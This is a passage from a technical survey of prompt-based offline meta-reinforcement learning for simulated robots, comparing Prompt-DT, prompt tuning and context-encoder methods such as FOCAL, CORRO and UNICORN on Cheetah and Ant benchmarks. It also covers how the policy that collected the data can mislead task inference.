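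Xu and colleagues also varied the length of the prompt, with these average returns over three training runs:

| Prompt steps K* | Segments J × length H | Cheetah-dir | Cheetah-vel | Ant-dir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 × 2 | 926.5 | −45.3 | 409.8 |
| 5 | 1 × 5 | 927.2 | −37.9 | 367.1 |
| 10 | 1 × 10 | 925.0 | −38.4 | 382.9 |
| 40 | 2 × 20 | 926.9 | −34.4 | 323.8 |

Prompt length made no difference in Cheetah-dir, and longer prompts helped a little in Cheetah-vel. In Ant-dir the shortest prompt did best and the longest did worst. Xu and colleagues suspect that some episodes in the Ant-dir "expert" data are poor, which would make a prompt built from several episodes more likely to include a bad one. They expected longer prompts to matter more in tasks with several stages, such as using a tool. They also report that Prompt-DT failed on ML10, a more varied collection of robot-arm tasks.

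A last experiment tested directions outside the training range. The policy trained on eight Ant-dir tasks, numbered between 8 and 37 in order of angle, and was tested on tasks 1, 4 and 41. If the 50 directions are evenly spaced around a full circle, the test directions are about 50, 29 and 29 degrees from the nearest training direction. Both prompted methods beat the baselines without prompts. Prompt-MT-BC did best, and Prompt-DT's results varied widely.

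*Prompt Tuning with Diffusion for Few-Shot Pre-trained Policy Generalization* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the same design. Prompt-DT had an average return of 526.0 with a five-step expert prompt and 52.7 without one. In the paper's ordinary Ant-dir test, within the training range, it scored 420.2. The two tests use different directions and training sets, so the higher score does not mean that extrapolation is easier, but there is no sign of a collapse. This may be because directions form a circle, so the test directions fall in a gap between training directions, and a legged robot with a symmetrical body can use much the same gait for all of them. Neither is true of a speed above the training range.

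### Identifying the task or copying the demonstration

A demonstration could help by identifying the task, so that the network produces behaviour it learned in training, or by supplying actions for the network to copy.

The prompt-length results suggest that the policy uses the prompt to identify the task rather than to copy the demonstrated behaviour, since two steps contain very little to copy. Expert recordings also make identification easy. An expert with a target speed of 2 runs at about 2 in almost every recorded state, so a single state is enough to reveal the target.

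Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning*, tested this idea directly. They removed the demonstration and gave the network the task's parameter instead: the target speed, the running direction or the target position. In another version they added learned tokens, which training adjusts together with the weights and which are identical for every task. The scores below are for unseen tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert that supplied the data:

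| Family | No prompt | Demonstration | Parameter | Parameter and learned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-vel | 48.7 | 91.6 | 92.3 | 88.4 |
| Ant-dir | 37.6 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 110.4 |
| Reach | 63.4 | 96.2 | 98.3 | 98.6 |
| Push | 113.4 | 132.9 | 142.4 | 159.9 |
| Pick and place | 51.6 | 82.5 | 92.6 | 92.5 |

The parameter alone, the one to three numbers that define the task, did at least as well as the demonstration in every family. Most of the differences are within the variation between training runs, with pick and place the clearest exception.

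The result changed when one policy had to learn ten different skills, such as closing a drawer and pressing a button, and then perform them with new object and goal positions. Demonstrations scored 63.1 and the parameter scored 57.9. A demonstration shows which skill to perform, whereas the parameter was still only a target position. But adding the learned tokens to the parameter raised the score to 74.6, even though those tokens contain no information about the particular task, so a lack of task information cannot be the whole reason for the parameter's lower score. Song and colleagues did not combine learned tokens with demonstrations, so it is unclear which prompt would score higher if both included them.

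There is also evidence that copying helps. Wang, Wang and Qi (2024), in *Hierarchical Prompt Decision Transformer*, split the demonstration's contribution into two parts. A *global token* averages information from all the demonstration's transitions and stays the same for the whole episode. *Adaptive tokens* change at every step: the program finds the three demonstration steps whose state and return-to-go are closest to the current ones, averages them and adds the result to the network's input. The robot thus receives an example of what the demonstrator did in a similar situation. Removing each part gave these returns:

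| Version | Cheetah-vel | Cheetah-dir | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | −26.7 | 959.4 | 569.5 |
| No global token | −33.0 | 680.8 | 568.0 |
| No adaptive tokens | −47.8 | 950.0 | 499.0 |

The global token mattered most in Cheetah-dir, where the policy has to distinguish forwards from backwards. In the other two families the adaptive tokens mattered more, and in pick and place the global token made almost no difference. The roles of the two kinds of token overlap, because a retrieved step also carries information about the task. Still, a policy that needed only the task's identity should have performed almost as well without the adaptive tokens.

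Wang, Wang and Qi also report the average return of the demonstrations. Prompt-DT exceeded it in Cheetah-dir (933.2 against 900.4) and Ant-dir (375.6 against 351.5), so it does more than copy the demonstrations. It fell about 20 per cent short in two families where the robot's physical parameters vary, one with a hopping robot (328.5 against 419.9) and one with a walking robot (347.4 against 438.9). Changes in dynamics may be harder to infer from a short segment than a direction or a goal, but the unseen bodies may also need movements that the policy learned less well.

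### Poor demonstrations

In these experiments, expert demonstrations of the test tasks came from a hand-written controller or from an agent already trained on the same task, so the new task had already been solved before the prompted policy attempted it. Song and colleagues compare this to showing students the solutions during a test. Demonstrations are easier to obtain for a robot arm that a person can guide through the task, but nobody can demonstrate a new running speed to a six-jointed robot by hand.

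Xu and colleagues examined what happens with worse demonstrations in Cheetah-vel. They took the first, middle and last 500 trajectories from each training agent's record as random, medium and expert data. They trained a policy on each quality of data and tested it with prompts of all three qualities:

- The policy trained on expert data did well with expert or medium prompts and badly with random ones.
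- The policy trained on medium data also did much worse with random prompts, and slightly better with expert ones.
- The policy trained on random data did not improve with better prompts.

The last result follows from how cloning uses a prompt. Agents at the start of training behave much the same whatever their target speed, so using the prompt barely improves the network's predictions of their recorded actions.

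Hu and colleagues measured the effect of poor prompts on a Prompt-DT policy in four families:

| Prompt | Cheetah-dir | Cheetah-vel | Ant-dir | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −46.2 | −146.6 | 110.5 | 264.1 |
| Random quality | 935.3 | −127.7 | 278.7 | 457.2 |
| Expert | 934.6 | −43.5 | 420.2 | 469.8 |

A random-quality prompt gave the full benefit of an expert prompt in Cheetah-dir, 94 per cent of it in reaching, 54 per cent in Ant-dir, and only 18 per cent in Cheetah-vel.

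The figure for Cheetah-vel is low even though the prompts contain enough information to determine the target speed, g. If the demonstrator barely moves, its reward at each step is about −g, apart from the penalty for effort, and this determines g because no target speed is negative. But a network trained on expert prompts has had little need to learn this calculation, since the demonstrator's speed already indicated the target. A nearly motionless demonstrator then looks like an expert with a target near zero. Xu and colleagues instead interpret their results as the policy matching the quality of its prompt. But a policy that has seen only expert prompts has had little chance to learn this, so context shift seems the more likely explanation.

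A perfect description of the task does not make up for poor training data. When Song and colleagues trained on medium instead of expert data in Cheetah-vel, the score with demonstration prompts of matching quality fell from 91.6 to 16.6. With the exact target speed as the prompt, it fell almost as far, from 92.3 to 19.3, because the policy had cloned poor running.

### Choosing and tuning prompts

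*Prompt-Tuning Bandits* (Rietz, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for good demonstration segments as a *bandit problem*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The program picks segments from a set of expert demonstrations, runs the frozen policy for one episode with them as the prompt, and records the return. From these trials it learns to predict how useful each segment is at each position in the prompt. It mostly picks the segments with the best predictions but sometimes tries others.

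One experiment compared random selection of demonstration segments with selection by a bandit, on a task where a point moves across a plane to one of 60 goals. With a single three-step segment, random selection fell short of the best possible return, while the bandit reached it within a few trial episodes. Random selection often picked segments from near the starting position, which look similar for many goals. With four segments per prompt, random selection was close to optimal. All the goals had appeared in training, so the experiment shows better selection among known tasks but does not show transfer to new ones. The bandit method needs both expert demonstrations and trial runs.

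Hu and colleagues generate a new prompt instead of selecting an existing one. Their Prompt Diffuser starts with random noise and removes it in stages until a short artificial trajectory remains. They train it to produce trajectories that resemble real prompts and help the frozen Prompt-DT policy predict the recorded actions. When these two aims conflict, the method keeps only the part of the second aim's update that does not interfere with the first.

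After tuning on a small amount of expert data from the new task, Prompt Diffuser raised the return from 469.8 to 555.7 in reaching, from −43.5 to −35.3 in Cheetah-vel and from 420.2 to 432.1 in Ant-dir. Across combinations of data and prompt quality in Cheetah-vel, it never scored below −34.4, and almost all its scores were between −34.4 and −32.5. An earlier tuning method, which adjusts an existing prompt, fell to about −90 when it started from a random one. Prompt Diffuser is a light form of fine-tuning, since it updates weights for each new task, but these belong to the generator and amount to 1.24 per cent of the policy's size.

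A prompt can be a table of learned numbers rather than something that looks like a trajectory, as in *Decomposed Prompt Decision Transformer for Efficient Unseen Task Generalization* by Zheng, Shen and colleagues. Each training task's prompt is the element-by-element product of a table shared by all tasks and a table specific to that task. The shared table is the starting point for a new task's prompt.

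With one trajectory from the new task for fine-tuning, this method scored higher than Prompt-DT in Cheetah-vel (−30.7 against −37.8) but lower in Ant-dir (384.3 against 412.0). Its score in Cheetah-vel depended heavily on the quality of the fine-tuning data, falling from −30.1 with expert data to −41.7 with medium data and −935.7 with random data.

Zheng and colleagues also tried adapting without demonstrations. They collected data in the new task by taking random actions, then adjusted the shared table until the network's internal signals had the same average and spread as in training. This scored 50.3 in Cheetah-dir, compared with 955.2 for fine-tuning on one trajectory. In Cheetah-vel it scored −139.9, only slightly better than the −148.2 of a Decision Transformer trained on the same tasks without a prompt. The weak results are understandable, because the training statistics combine all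 the tasks, so matching them does little to show which task the robot faces.

Meta-DT, published in 2024, takes its prompt from the agent's own earlier attempts at the task instead of from an expert demonstration. It first trains a world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward, together with an encoder that turns recent transitions into a task vector. The transformer receives this vector as an extra input. For the prompt, Meta-DT chooses the segment of the earlier attempts that the world model predicts worst, since that segment is likely to contain information missing from the vector. The agent therefore has to make some attempts at the task before it has a prompt.

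### Adding language models

Robot datasets are small compared with collections of text, so some researchers start from a network already trained to predict words. In *Pre-trained Language Models Improve the Fewshot Prompt Ability of Decision Transformer*, Yang and Xu (2024) began with DistilGPT2, a language model with 82 million parameters. They replaced its word inputs and outputs with layers for states, actions and returns, froze the original weights and trained small additions to them. They also added a loss to make the network's internal representations of prompts from different tasks more distinct.

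The results are weaker than the title suggests. Yang and Xu tested two versions of the extra loss against their own run of Prompt-DT. The better version in each family raised the return from 933.9 to 951.7 in Cheetah-dir, from −34.7 to −31.6 in Cheetah-vel and from 396.1 to 412.5 in Ant-dir. The other version scored only 374.1 in Ant-dir. Both versions did worse than Prompt-DT on the two arm tasks. In reaching, the better one scored 528.2, compared with 692.3 for Prompt-DT. Yang and Xu suggest that the difference between language and control may be too large.

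Zheng and colleagues also started from a language model. When they removed its pretrained weights, performance in Cheetah-vel fell from −30.7 to −48.1. Both versions train the same 1.42 million parameters out of more than 100 million, so the rest of the network without pretrained weights apparently kept its random starting values. If so, the test shows that frozen language weights are better than frozen random ones, but it doesn't compare them with a network trained fully on robot data.

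*LLM-Driven Policy Diffusion* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) gives the policy two prompts, a text description of the task and one trajectory of states and actions. A frozen Llama 3 model encodes the description as a vector, and a separate transformer encodes the trajectory as another. The policy generates each action by gradually removing noise, and its training favours both actions that resemble the recorded ones and actions with high estimated returns.

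Zhang and Guo trained it on three arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and tested it on three others, with these success rates:

| Unseen task | Both prompts | Text only | Trajectory only | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | 75.2% | 72.0% | 70.1% | 67.3% |
| Inserting the hand | 78.7% | 75.4% | 72.2% | 69.3% |
| Picking from a bin | 74.7% | 70.1% | 64.6% | 61.5% |

The success rates are striking for tasks of a new kind, but the prompts account for only 8 to 13 percentage points. Most of the success remains when the policy receives no prompt, so it comes from the current state and what the policy learned in training. Text helped more than the trajectory in all three tasks, even though the trajectory again came from an agent trained on the test task. The full system beat the best of four earlier methods on each task by 2 to 8 points.

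### The same benchmarks in 2026

In October 2026, *DaCe-DT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still reported results on Cheetah-dir, Cheetah-vel and Ant-dir. The method retrieves a new prompt at every step, choosing the high-return segment most similar to the robot's recent history. It also learns a prompt length for each training task and corrects the target return when a separate network estimates that the target is unrealistic.

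Its experiments on arm tasks support the expectation that longer prompts matter in tasks with several stages. Five prompt steps were enough for 100 per cent success in reaching, but pushing a coffee cup needed 30 steps for 80 per cent success. With 30 training tasks, Prompt-DT succeeded in 71.3 per cent of attempts. Retrieval alone raised this to 85.3 per cent, learned prompt lengths alone to 83.7 per cent, and all three changes together to 93.3 per cent. These figures are for tasks in the training data.

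The table puts the published returns for the three running families side by side:

| Method | Source | Cheetah-dir | Cheetah-vel | Ant-dir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-DT, random-quality prompt | Hu and colleagues | 935.3 | −127.7 | 278.7 |
| Prompt-DT, expert prompt | Hu and colleagues | 934.6 | −43.5 | 420.2 |
| Prompt Diffuser | Hu and colleagues | 945.3 | −35.3 | 432.1 |
| Decomposed prompt, fine-tuned | Zheng and colleagues | 955.2 | −30.7 | 384.3 |
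| Global and adaptive tokens | Wang, Wang and Qi | 959.4 | −26.7 | 383.3 |
| DaCe-DT | Wang and colleagues (2026) | 966.9 | −22.0 | 355.9 |
| Fine-tuning on full data | Hu and colleagues | 950.6 | −23.0 | 494.2 |

Small differences between rows mean little, because the published return for Prompt-DT itself varies between papers. With expert prompts, it ranges from 367 to 420 in Ant-dir and from −43.5 to −34.7 in Cheetah-vel. The newer methods have made clear progress in Cheetah-vel, where DaCe-DT matches fine-tuning on full data. In Ant-dir, only Prompt Diffuser exceeds the highest figure for Prompt-DT, and all the prompted methods remain well below full fine-tuning.

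Wang, Wang and colleagues report that DaCe-DT beats Prompt-DT in all three families, but their Prompt-DT figures are identical to those Hu and colleagues obtained with random-quality prompts. DaCe-DT retrieved its prompts from expert segments. Against Prompt-DT with expert prompts, DaCe-DT's lead in Cheetah-vel shrinks from about 106 points to about 22, and it trails by 64 points in Ant-dir.

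## Task vectors inferred from recorded transitions, and how the data collector misleads them

Prompt-DT passes recorded steps to the policy unchanged and trains it by imitation. *Context-based offline meta-reinforcement learning* instead compresses the steps into a task vector z and trains a policy that takes z as an input to maximise its estimated return. The policy can therefore do better than the recorded behaviour, but it relies entirely on z to identify the task, so even a capable policy will carry out the wrong task if z is wrong.

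### Encoder, critic and actor

Li, Yang and Luo (2020), in *FOCAL*, introduced a design that many later methods modify. It has three networks:

- The *encoder* turns one transition, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, into a list of numbers between −1 and 1. The task vector z is the average over a batch of transitions, so their order does not matter.
- The *critic*, Q(s, a, z), estimates the discounted return that follows action a in state s of the task.
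- The *actor*, π(a | s, z), is the policy.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw batches of transitions from the datasets of several training tasks.
2. Compute a vector for each batch and update the encoder with a distance loss.
3. Move the critic's estimate Q(s, a, z) towards r + γQ(s′, a′, z), where a′ is the action the actor would take in the next state s′.
4. Update the actor to raise Q, minus a penalty for differing from the behaviour policy.

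The penalty keeps the actor close to the data, where the critic's estimates are more reliable. At test time, FOCAL encodes a batch of recorded transitions from the new task and runs the actor with the resulting vector.

For vectors zᵢ and zⱼ from tasks i and j, the distance loss is

‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² if i = j

β / (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ⁿ + ε) if i ≠ j

The loss pulls the vectors of two batches together if both batches come from the same task. Otherwise it pushes the vectors apart, most strongly when they almost coincide. The constant β sets the strength of the push, ε prevents division by zero, and n is 1 or 2.

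A loss that rewarded squared distance between task vectors would work less well than FOCAL's inverse-square loss. Suppose there are four tasks and each vector is a single number between −1 and 1. Putting two tasks at each end gives a total squared distance of 16 over all pairs, while spacing them evenly gives only about 8.9. The squared reward therefore favours an arrangement in which the policy cannot distinguish the two tasks at either end. FOCAL's loss adds a penalty of β/ε for every pair that coincides. Li, Yang and Luo found that, with the inverse-square loss, 86 per cent of pairs of vectors from different Cheetah-Vel tasks were further apart than random vectors typically are, compared with 51 per cent with squared distance.

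In the main version of FOCAL, the critic's errors do not update the encoder. When they did in an experiment on a simulated walking robot, the vectors for different tasks became less distinct and returns fell. But with a milder form of the penalty for departing from the data, joint training did about as well as separate training, or better.

### Recognising the collector instead of the task

FOCAL's loss requires only that the encoder produce similar vectors for batches from the same dataset and different vectors for batches from different datasets. Since the loss does not refer to rewards or dynamics, and each dataset has its own behaviour policy, the encoder can achieve a low loss by identifying the policy that collected the data.

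Suppose a point robot starts at 0 on a line and has a goal at either −1 or +1. After each step, its reward is minus its distance from the goal. In the training data, each collector walks to its own goal in two steps:

| Data | Positions reached | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Training, goal at −1 | −0.5, −1 | −0.5, 0 |
| Training, goal at +1 | 0.5, 1 | −0.5, 0 |
| Test prompt, goal at +1, collector walks left | −0.5, −1 | −1.5, −2 |

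The rewards are identical in the two training datasets, so an encoder can separate the tasks perfectly by position alone. It might output a number near −1 for positions on the left and near +1 for positions on the right.

The rewards of −1.5 and −2 in the test prompt rule out a goal at −1, but the encoder still outputs the vector for that goal because the collector walked left. The actor then walks to −1 and stays there. Its return over a 20-step episode is −39.5, compared with −0.5 for the correct vector. If the robot gathers its own prompts, the mistake can also persist, because a robot that starts with the left-hand vector walks left, and the encoder then returns the same vector again.

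*Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (Yuan and Lu, 2022) describes the same fault in a two-dimensional navigation task and measures its effect on simulated robots. Each prompt was one trajectory from an unseen task, collected either by an agent trained on that task or by agents trained on arbitrary tasks. The table gives average returns for four encoders, including the paper's own method, CORRO. Offline PEARL trains its encoder only through the critic's errors, and the last encoder learned from the true task parameters.

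| Encoder | Cheetah-Vel, matching collector | Cheetah-Vel, other collectors | Ant-Dir, matching collector | Ant-Dir, other collectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline PEARL | −31.2 | −242.7 | 155.4 | 141.5 |
| FOCAL | −38.0 | −204.1 | 109.8 | 53.5 |
| CORRO | −33.7 | −89.7 | 156.8 | 154.7 |
| Trained on true parameters | −31.6 | −32.1 | 136.0 | 131.7 |

The last row shows that the unfamiliar prompts contained enough information to identify the target speed. FOCAL and Offline PEARL had not learned to extract it.

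Prompts from a uniformly random policy did much less harm. With them, FOCAL scored −41.6 in Cheetah-Vel and Offline PEARL scored −35.4. This is probably because the training datasets included the agents' poor early episodes. These look much alike at every target speed, so the encoder could only tell them apart by their rewards. A policy that runs well at the wrong speed is more misleading because it looks like an expert at another task.

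When the training data contain only expert behaviour, the encoder also infers the task poorly from random prompts. Li, Yang and Luo tested FOCAL on a navigation task that gives a reward only near the goal. When trained on expert data, it scored 8.16 with expert prompts and 4.43 with random ones. Random walkers may miss the goal and so provide little information, but a version trained on medium-quality data still scored 6.76 with random prompts, so much of the expert version's drop in score came from its encoder.

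### When the data cannot separate two tasks

In the two-goal example, the data contain no evidence against the shortcut. Exactly the same two datasets could come from a single task with both goals, where the reward is minus the distance to the nearer goal and the robot sometimes walks left and sometimes right. Even unlimited data of this kind could not show whether there are two tasks or one.

Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020), in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, call this problem *MDP ambiguity*, where MDP stands for Markov decision process. Data are ambiguous if a single MDP, run with two different policies, could have produced the data of two training tasks. According to the paper, ambiguity cannot arise if, for every two tasks, some state-action pair appears in both datasets and leads to different rewards or next states in the two tasks.

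Tasks with sparse rewards often violate this condition, because each trained agent visits only the area around its own goal. Dorfman and colleagues expect Cheetah-Vel to satisfy it, since its rewards differ almost everywhere. Yet FOCAL's return on Cheetah-Vel fell from −38.0 to −204.1 with data from unfamiliar collectors. An encoder may still learn the shortcut even when identifiable data make it possible to learn the right rule.

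Their remedy for ambiguous data is *reward relabelling*. The program takes a trajectory from one task, replaces its rewards with those another task would have given, and adds the result to the other task's dataset. In the two-goal example, it would copy the leftward walk into the data for the goal at +1, with rewards of −1.5 and −2. Both datasets would then contain the same walk with different rewards, so no single task could have produced both.

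Relabelling requires that the tasks differ only in their rewards and that the reward function of every training task is known. Dorfman and colleagues consider the second requirement mild, because engineers normally write the reward function themselves. If the dynamics differ, the recorded next states would be wrong for the other task. In that case, the paper recommends collecting data in every task with policies drawn at random from all the collectors, but this cannot repair an existing dataset.

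The experiments covered seven families of tasks. Relabelling or mixed collection was essential where collectors rarely visited the same informative states, for example when a robot had to find a hidden goal on a semicircle. Neither made much difference where rewards or dynamics differed almost everywhere. Without relabelling, the robot treated the first point it reached on the semicircle as the goal. The training data made this mistake likely because the collectors had learned to go straight to their own goals.

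### Removing the collector from the vector

Relabelling changes the data, whereas most later methods change the encoder's training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, compare several of them in a framework called UNICORN. It divides a prompt X into the states and actions, X_b, which depend heavily on the collector, and the rewards and next states, X_t, which the task determines once the state and action are fixed. The information that z contains about the prompt then splits into two parts:

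I(z; X) = I(z; X_t | X_b) + I(z; X_b)

I(z; X_b) measures what the vector reveals about where the collector went and what it did. I(z; X_t | X_b) measures what it reveals about rewards and next states beyond what the states and actions already show. If M is the identity of the task, then up to a constant

I(z; X_t | X_b) ≤ I(z; M) ≤ I(z; X)

Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that FOCAL's loss corresponds to maximising I(z; X), an upper bound on I(z; M). Raising this bound does not guarantee a higher I(z; M), because the increase can come entirely from information about the data collector.

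To maximise the lower bound, **CORRO** takes a real transition and creates alternatives with the same state and action but the reward and next state of other tasks. It trains the encoder to give the real transition a vector similar to that of another transition from the same task and different from those of the alternatives. Because the state and action are identical, the encoder can distinguish the real transition from the alternatives only by the reward and next state.

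An offline learner cannot try the same action in another task, so CORRO has to generate the outcomes that action might have had in other tasks. One version uses a generative model trained on all the datasets together, and another adds random noise to the reward. In a navigation task where the collectors went in different directions, most places appeared in only one task's data, so the generative model could not produce varied outcomes. That version's return was −9.41, about as bad as random behaviour, compared with −5.19 for the version with reward noise.

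The matched alternatives explain only part of CORRO's advantage. In Cheetah-Vel with unfamiliar collectors, Yuan and Lu also trained a version that compared transitions from different tasks without matching their states and actions. It scored −97.6, close to the generative version's −89.7 and far better than FOCAL's −204.1. Most of the gain apparently came from applying the loss to single transitions instead of whole trajectories, since a single transition contains less information about the collector's habits.

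**CSRO**, from 2023, keeps FOCAL's loss and adds a penalty on the information that z shares with states and actions. An extra network q predicts the vector from a state and action alone, and the penalty is

E_i [ log q(zᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ) − E_j log q(zⱼ | sᵢ, aᵢ) ]

The penalty is large when states and actions from a task predict that task's vector much better than the vectors of other tasks. In the two-goal example, position predicts the vector perfectly, so the penalty is high.

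**UNICORN** also introduces two methods. The supervised one trains a classifier to identify the training task from z. The self-supervised one, which usually did better, trains a decoder to predict the reward and next state from the state, the action and z, and adds FOCAL's loss with an adjustable weight.

*Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen, 2024) presents **ER-TRL**, which trains a generator network to imitate the recorded actions from the state, z and random noise. If z encodes the collector's habits, the generated actions for a given state will be very similar. The encoder's loss therefore includes −½ log det Σ, where Σ is the covariance of the generated actions, to favour values of z that leave those actions spread out. ER-TRL also keeps FOCAL's distance loss to separate the tasks.

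All four methods need some overlap between the datasets. In the two-goal data, position alone predicts the reward, so UNICORN's decoder can predict it without using z. Position also predicts any vector that separates the goals, so CSRO's penalty would remove the task information along with the shortcut. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that CORRO's return on Ant-Dir was 148 when it was trained on mixed-quality data and −4 when it was trained on expert data. They suggest that expert datasets overlap too little to produce good alternatives.

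### How well the remedies work

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared these methods, except ER-TRL, on unseen tasks. Each entry gives the average return with prompts from familiar collectors, followed by the return with prompts from all the collectors of all the tasks:

| Method | Cheetah-dir | Cheetah-vel | Ant-dir | Walker, varied body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 1186 → 861 | −22 → −97 | 217 → 173 | 308 → 286 |
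| CORRO | 704 → 245 | −37 → −112 | 148 → 120 | 277 → 213 |
| CSRO | 1180 → 458 | −28 → −102 | 276 → 233 | 310 → 279 |
| UNICORN, self-supervised | 1307 → 1296 | −22 → −94 | 267 → 236 | 419 → 407 |
| Prompt-DT | 1176 → −25 | −118 → −249 | 1 → 0 | 185 → 156 |

UNICORN almost eliminated the loss in Cheetah-dir. In Cheetah-vel, its return with unfamiliar collectors was only three points better than FOCAL's, which is within the variation between training runs. None of the encoders solved the problem in Cheetah-vel.

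CORRO did worse than FOCAL with unfamiliar collectors in all four families, although the theory suggests it should do better because it maximises the safer bound. Yuan and Lu, by contrast, found that CORRO did better in Cheetah-Vel and Ant-Dir. The two studies used different reinforcement-learning algorithms and datasets, so the encoder loss is evidently not the only thing that affects the results.

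Prompt-DT's performance suffered most in Cheetah-dir, where it scored −25 with unfamiliar collectors. When Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced its recorded segment with a UNICORN task vector, the same kind of transformer scored 1186. With a FOCAL vector, it scored 652. Much of Prompt-DT's weakness in this task family therefore came from using the raw segment as its prompt.

### Flows and world models

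Two methods from 2026 replace or extend the encoder with more elaborate models. FLORA, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference*, changes the shape of the distribution from which it draws task vectors. Many earlier probabilistic encoders use a Gaussian, which has a single peak. FLORA passes a Gaussian sample through a chain of invertible functions, each of the form

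f(z) = z + u · l(wᵀz + b)

where u, w and b are learned and l is a smooth function. The resulting distribution can have several peaks, which may suit data from several kinds of task and collector. FLORA also makes its critic more cautious about unfamiliar actions.

FLORA had an average success rate of 86 per cent on eight families of robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with new object and goal positions. FOCAL reached 80 per cent, UNICORN 76, and CSRO and ER-TRL 74 each. FLORA's largest gain was in sliding a plate backwards, where it succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts and FOCAL in 62. In pushing an object, FLORA and UNICORN both succeeded in 50 per cent. The prompts came from the test tasks' own datasets, so this experiment did not test resistance to context shift. FOCAL's lead over UNICORN, CSRO and ER-TRL, which were designed to resist that shift, suggests that their extra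 losses can reduce success when the prompts are familiar.

*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MetaSTAR, a world model that compresses each state and the preceding reward into a hidden code. A transformer then predicts the next code from the earlier codes and actions. A learned token at the end of the sequence combines information from the whole history to produce z. Since the model receives the actions as inputs, it does not need z to predict the collector's next action.

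The paper includes a theorem that bounds how much the collector can influence z. If the prediction loss is at most ε, the distributions of z under two collectors differ by less than √(2ε), on a scale from 0 to 1. However, MetaSTAR's training stops reducing this loss once it reaches 1. The bound is then 1.41, which is above the largest possible difference, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

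In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026) also train task vectors through prediction, but they predict several steps ahead. They report that this helps the vectors capture differences in dynamics and prevents them from collapsing to the same value.

### Prompts the agent gathers for itself

A prompt can be supplied only if somebody has already collected data in the new task. Otherwise, the agent must gather its own. It usually starts with a default task vector, records transitions, encodes them into a new vector and continues with that. The learned policy now collects the data, and may do so using the wrong vector.

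Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues tested five methods both ways on eight families of simulated robots. These are average scores on unseen, within-range tasks, where 0 is a random agent and 100 an expert:

| Method | Supplied prompts | Self-collected prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline PEARL | 69.4 | 56.6 | 12.8 |
| FOCAL | 71.5 | 62.4 | 9.1 |
| CSRO | 72.6 | 67.6 | 5.0 |
| UNICORN | 72.9 | 61.7 | 11.2 |
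| ER-TRL | 83.8 | 77.4 | 6.4 |

The losses varied widely between families. When a four-legged robot had to reach a goal, Offline PEARL's score fell from 99.0 to 49.1 and ER-TRL's from 107.7 to 93.1. With a hopping robot of varying mass, most methods lost little or nothing.

ER-TRL scored highest with self-collected prompts, but it was already 11 points ahead with supplied ones, so most of its lead does not come from handling context shift. The lead does not always come from more informative vectors either. On a walking robot of varying mass, ER-TRL scored 77.5 with supplied prompts and UNICORN scored 56.7, although simple regression models recovered the mass about equally well from both methods' vectors. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues found that the entropy term tended to help more when the experts for different tasks behaved more differently, but the correlation of 0.75 was not statistically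 significant with so few families.

Qian and colleagues made a similar comparison, again with supplied prompts first and self-collected prompts second. In the two sparse families, the robot receives a reward only near the goal or target speed:

| Method | Ant-Dir | Sparse navigation | Sparse Cheetah-Vel |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 194 → 115 | 28 → 5 | 242 → 196 |
| CORRO | 183 → 149 | 38 → 10 | 260 → 216 |
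| CSRO | 141 → 109 | 13 → 4 | 169 → 137 |
| UNICORN | 210 → 140 | 40 → 6 | 238 → 212 |
| MetaSTAR | 236 → 230 | 42 → 21 | 296 → 260 |

MetaSTAR lost almost nothing in Ant-Dir, while the other methods lost 19 to 41 per cent. It had no advantage in ordinary Cheetah-Vel, where it fell from −33 to −60 and FOCAL fell from −36 to −57. MetaSTAR's gains do not come from the encoder alone. It also trains its actor on imagined episodes with a cautious critic, and removing either the critic's caution or the world model's loss usually reduced returns.

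In sparse navigation, every method lost at least half its return. Context shift is probably only part of the reason. A robot that never comes near the goal collects a prompt with no positive reward, which shows only where the goal is not. Even a perfect encoder could not locate the goal from such a prompt, so the robot also needs a good way to explore.

CSRO changes the initial exploration as well as the encoder. The agent begins with random actions instead of acting on a default task vector, so its first record does not reflect a guess about the task. Yuan and Lu's results suggest why this can help. In Cheetah-Vel, random prompts were far less misleading than prompts from agents trained on other tasks. Random actions are less useful when the agent must travel far to find any reward.

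IDAQ, another method from 2023, selects the prompt from the agent's own episodes. The agent tries several, and IDAQ keeps those that resemble the offline data, judging them by their returns or by how accurately a set of learned models predicts them. In the two-goal example with the goal at +1, walking left gives a return of −39.5 and walking right gives −0.5. IDAQ would keep the rightward episode, and even the encoder that uses only position would then give the correct vector. IDAQ does not stop the encoder from relying on position alone.

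This selection requires extra episodes and a threshold for what counts as familiar. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues point out that on an out-of-range task every episode may look unfamiliar, leaving no prompt. Poor training data cause the opposite error. In FLORA's pushing task, IDAQ succeeded in 18 per cent of attempts and FOCAL in 46 per cent. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute IDAQ's lower success rate to the many poor trajectories in the dataset, which led it to accept poor episodes as familiar.

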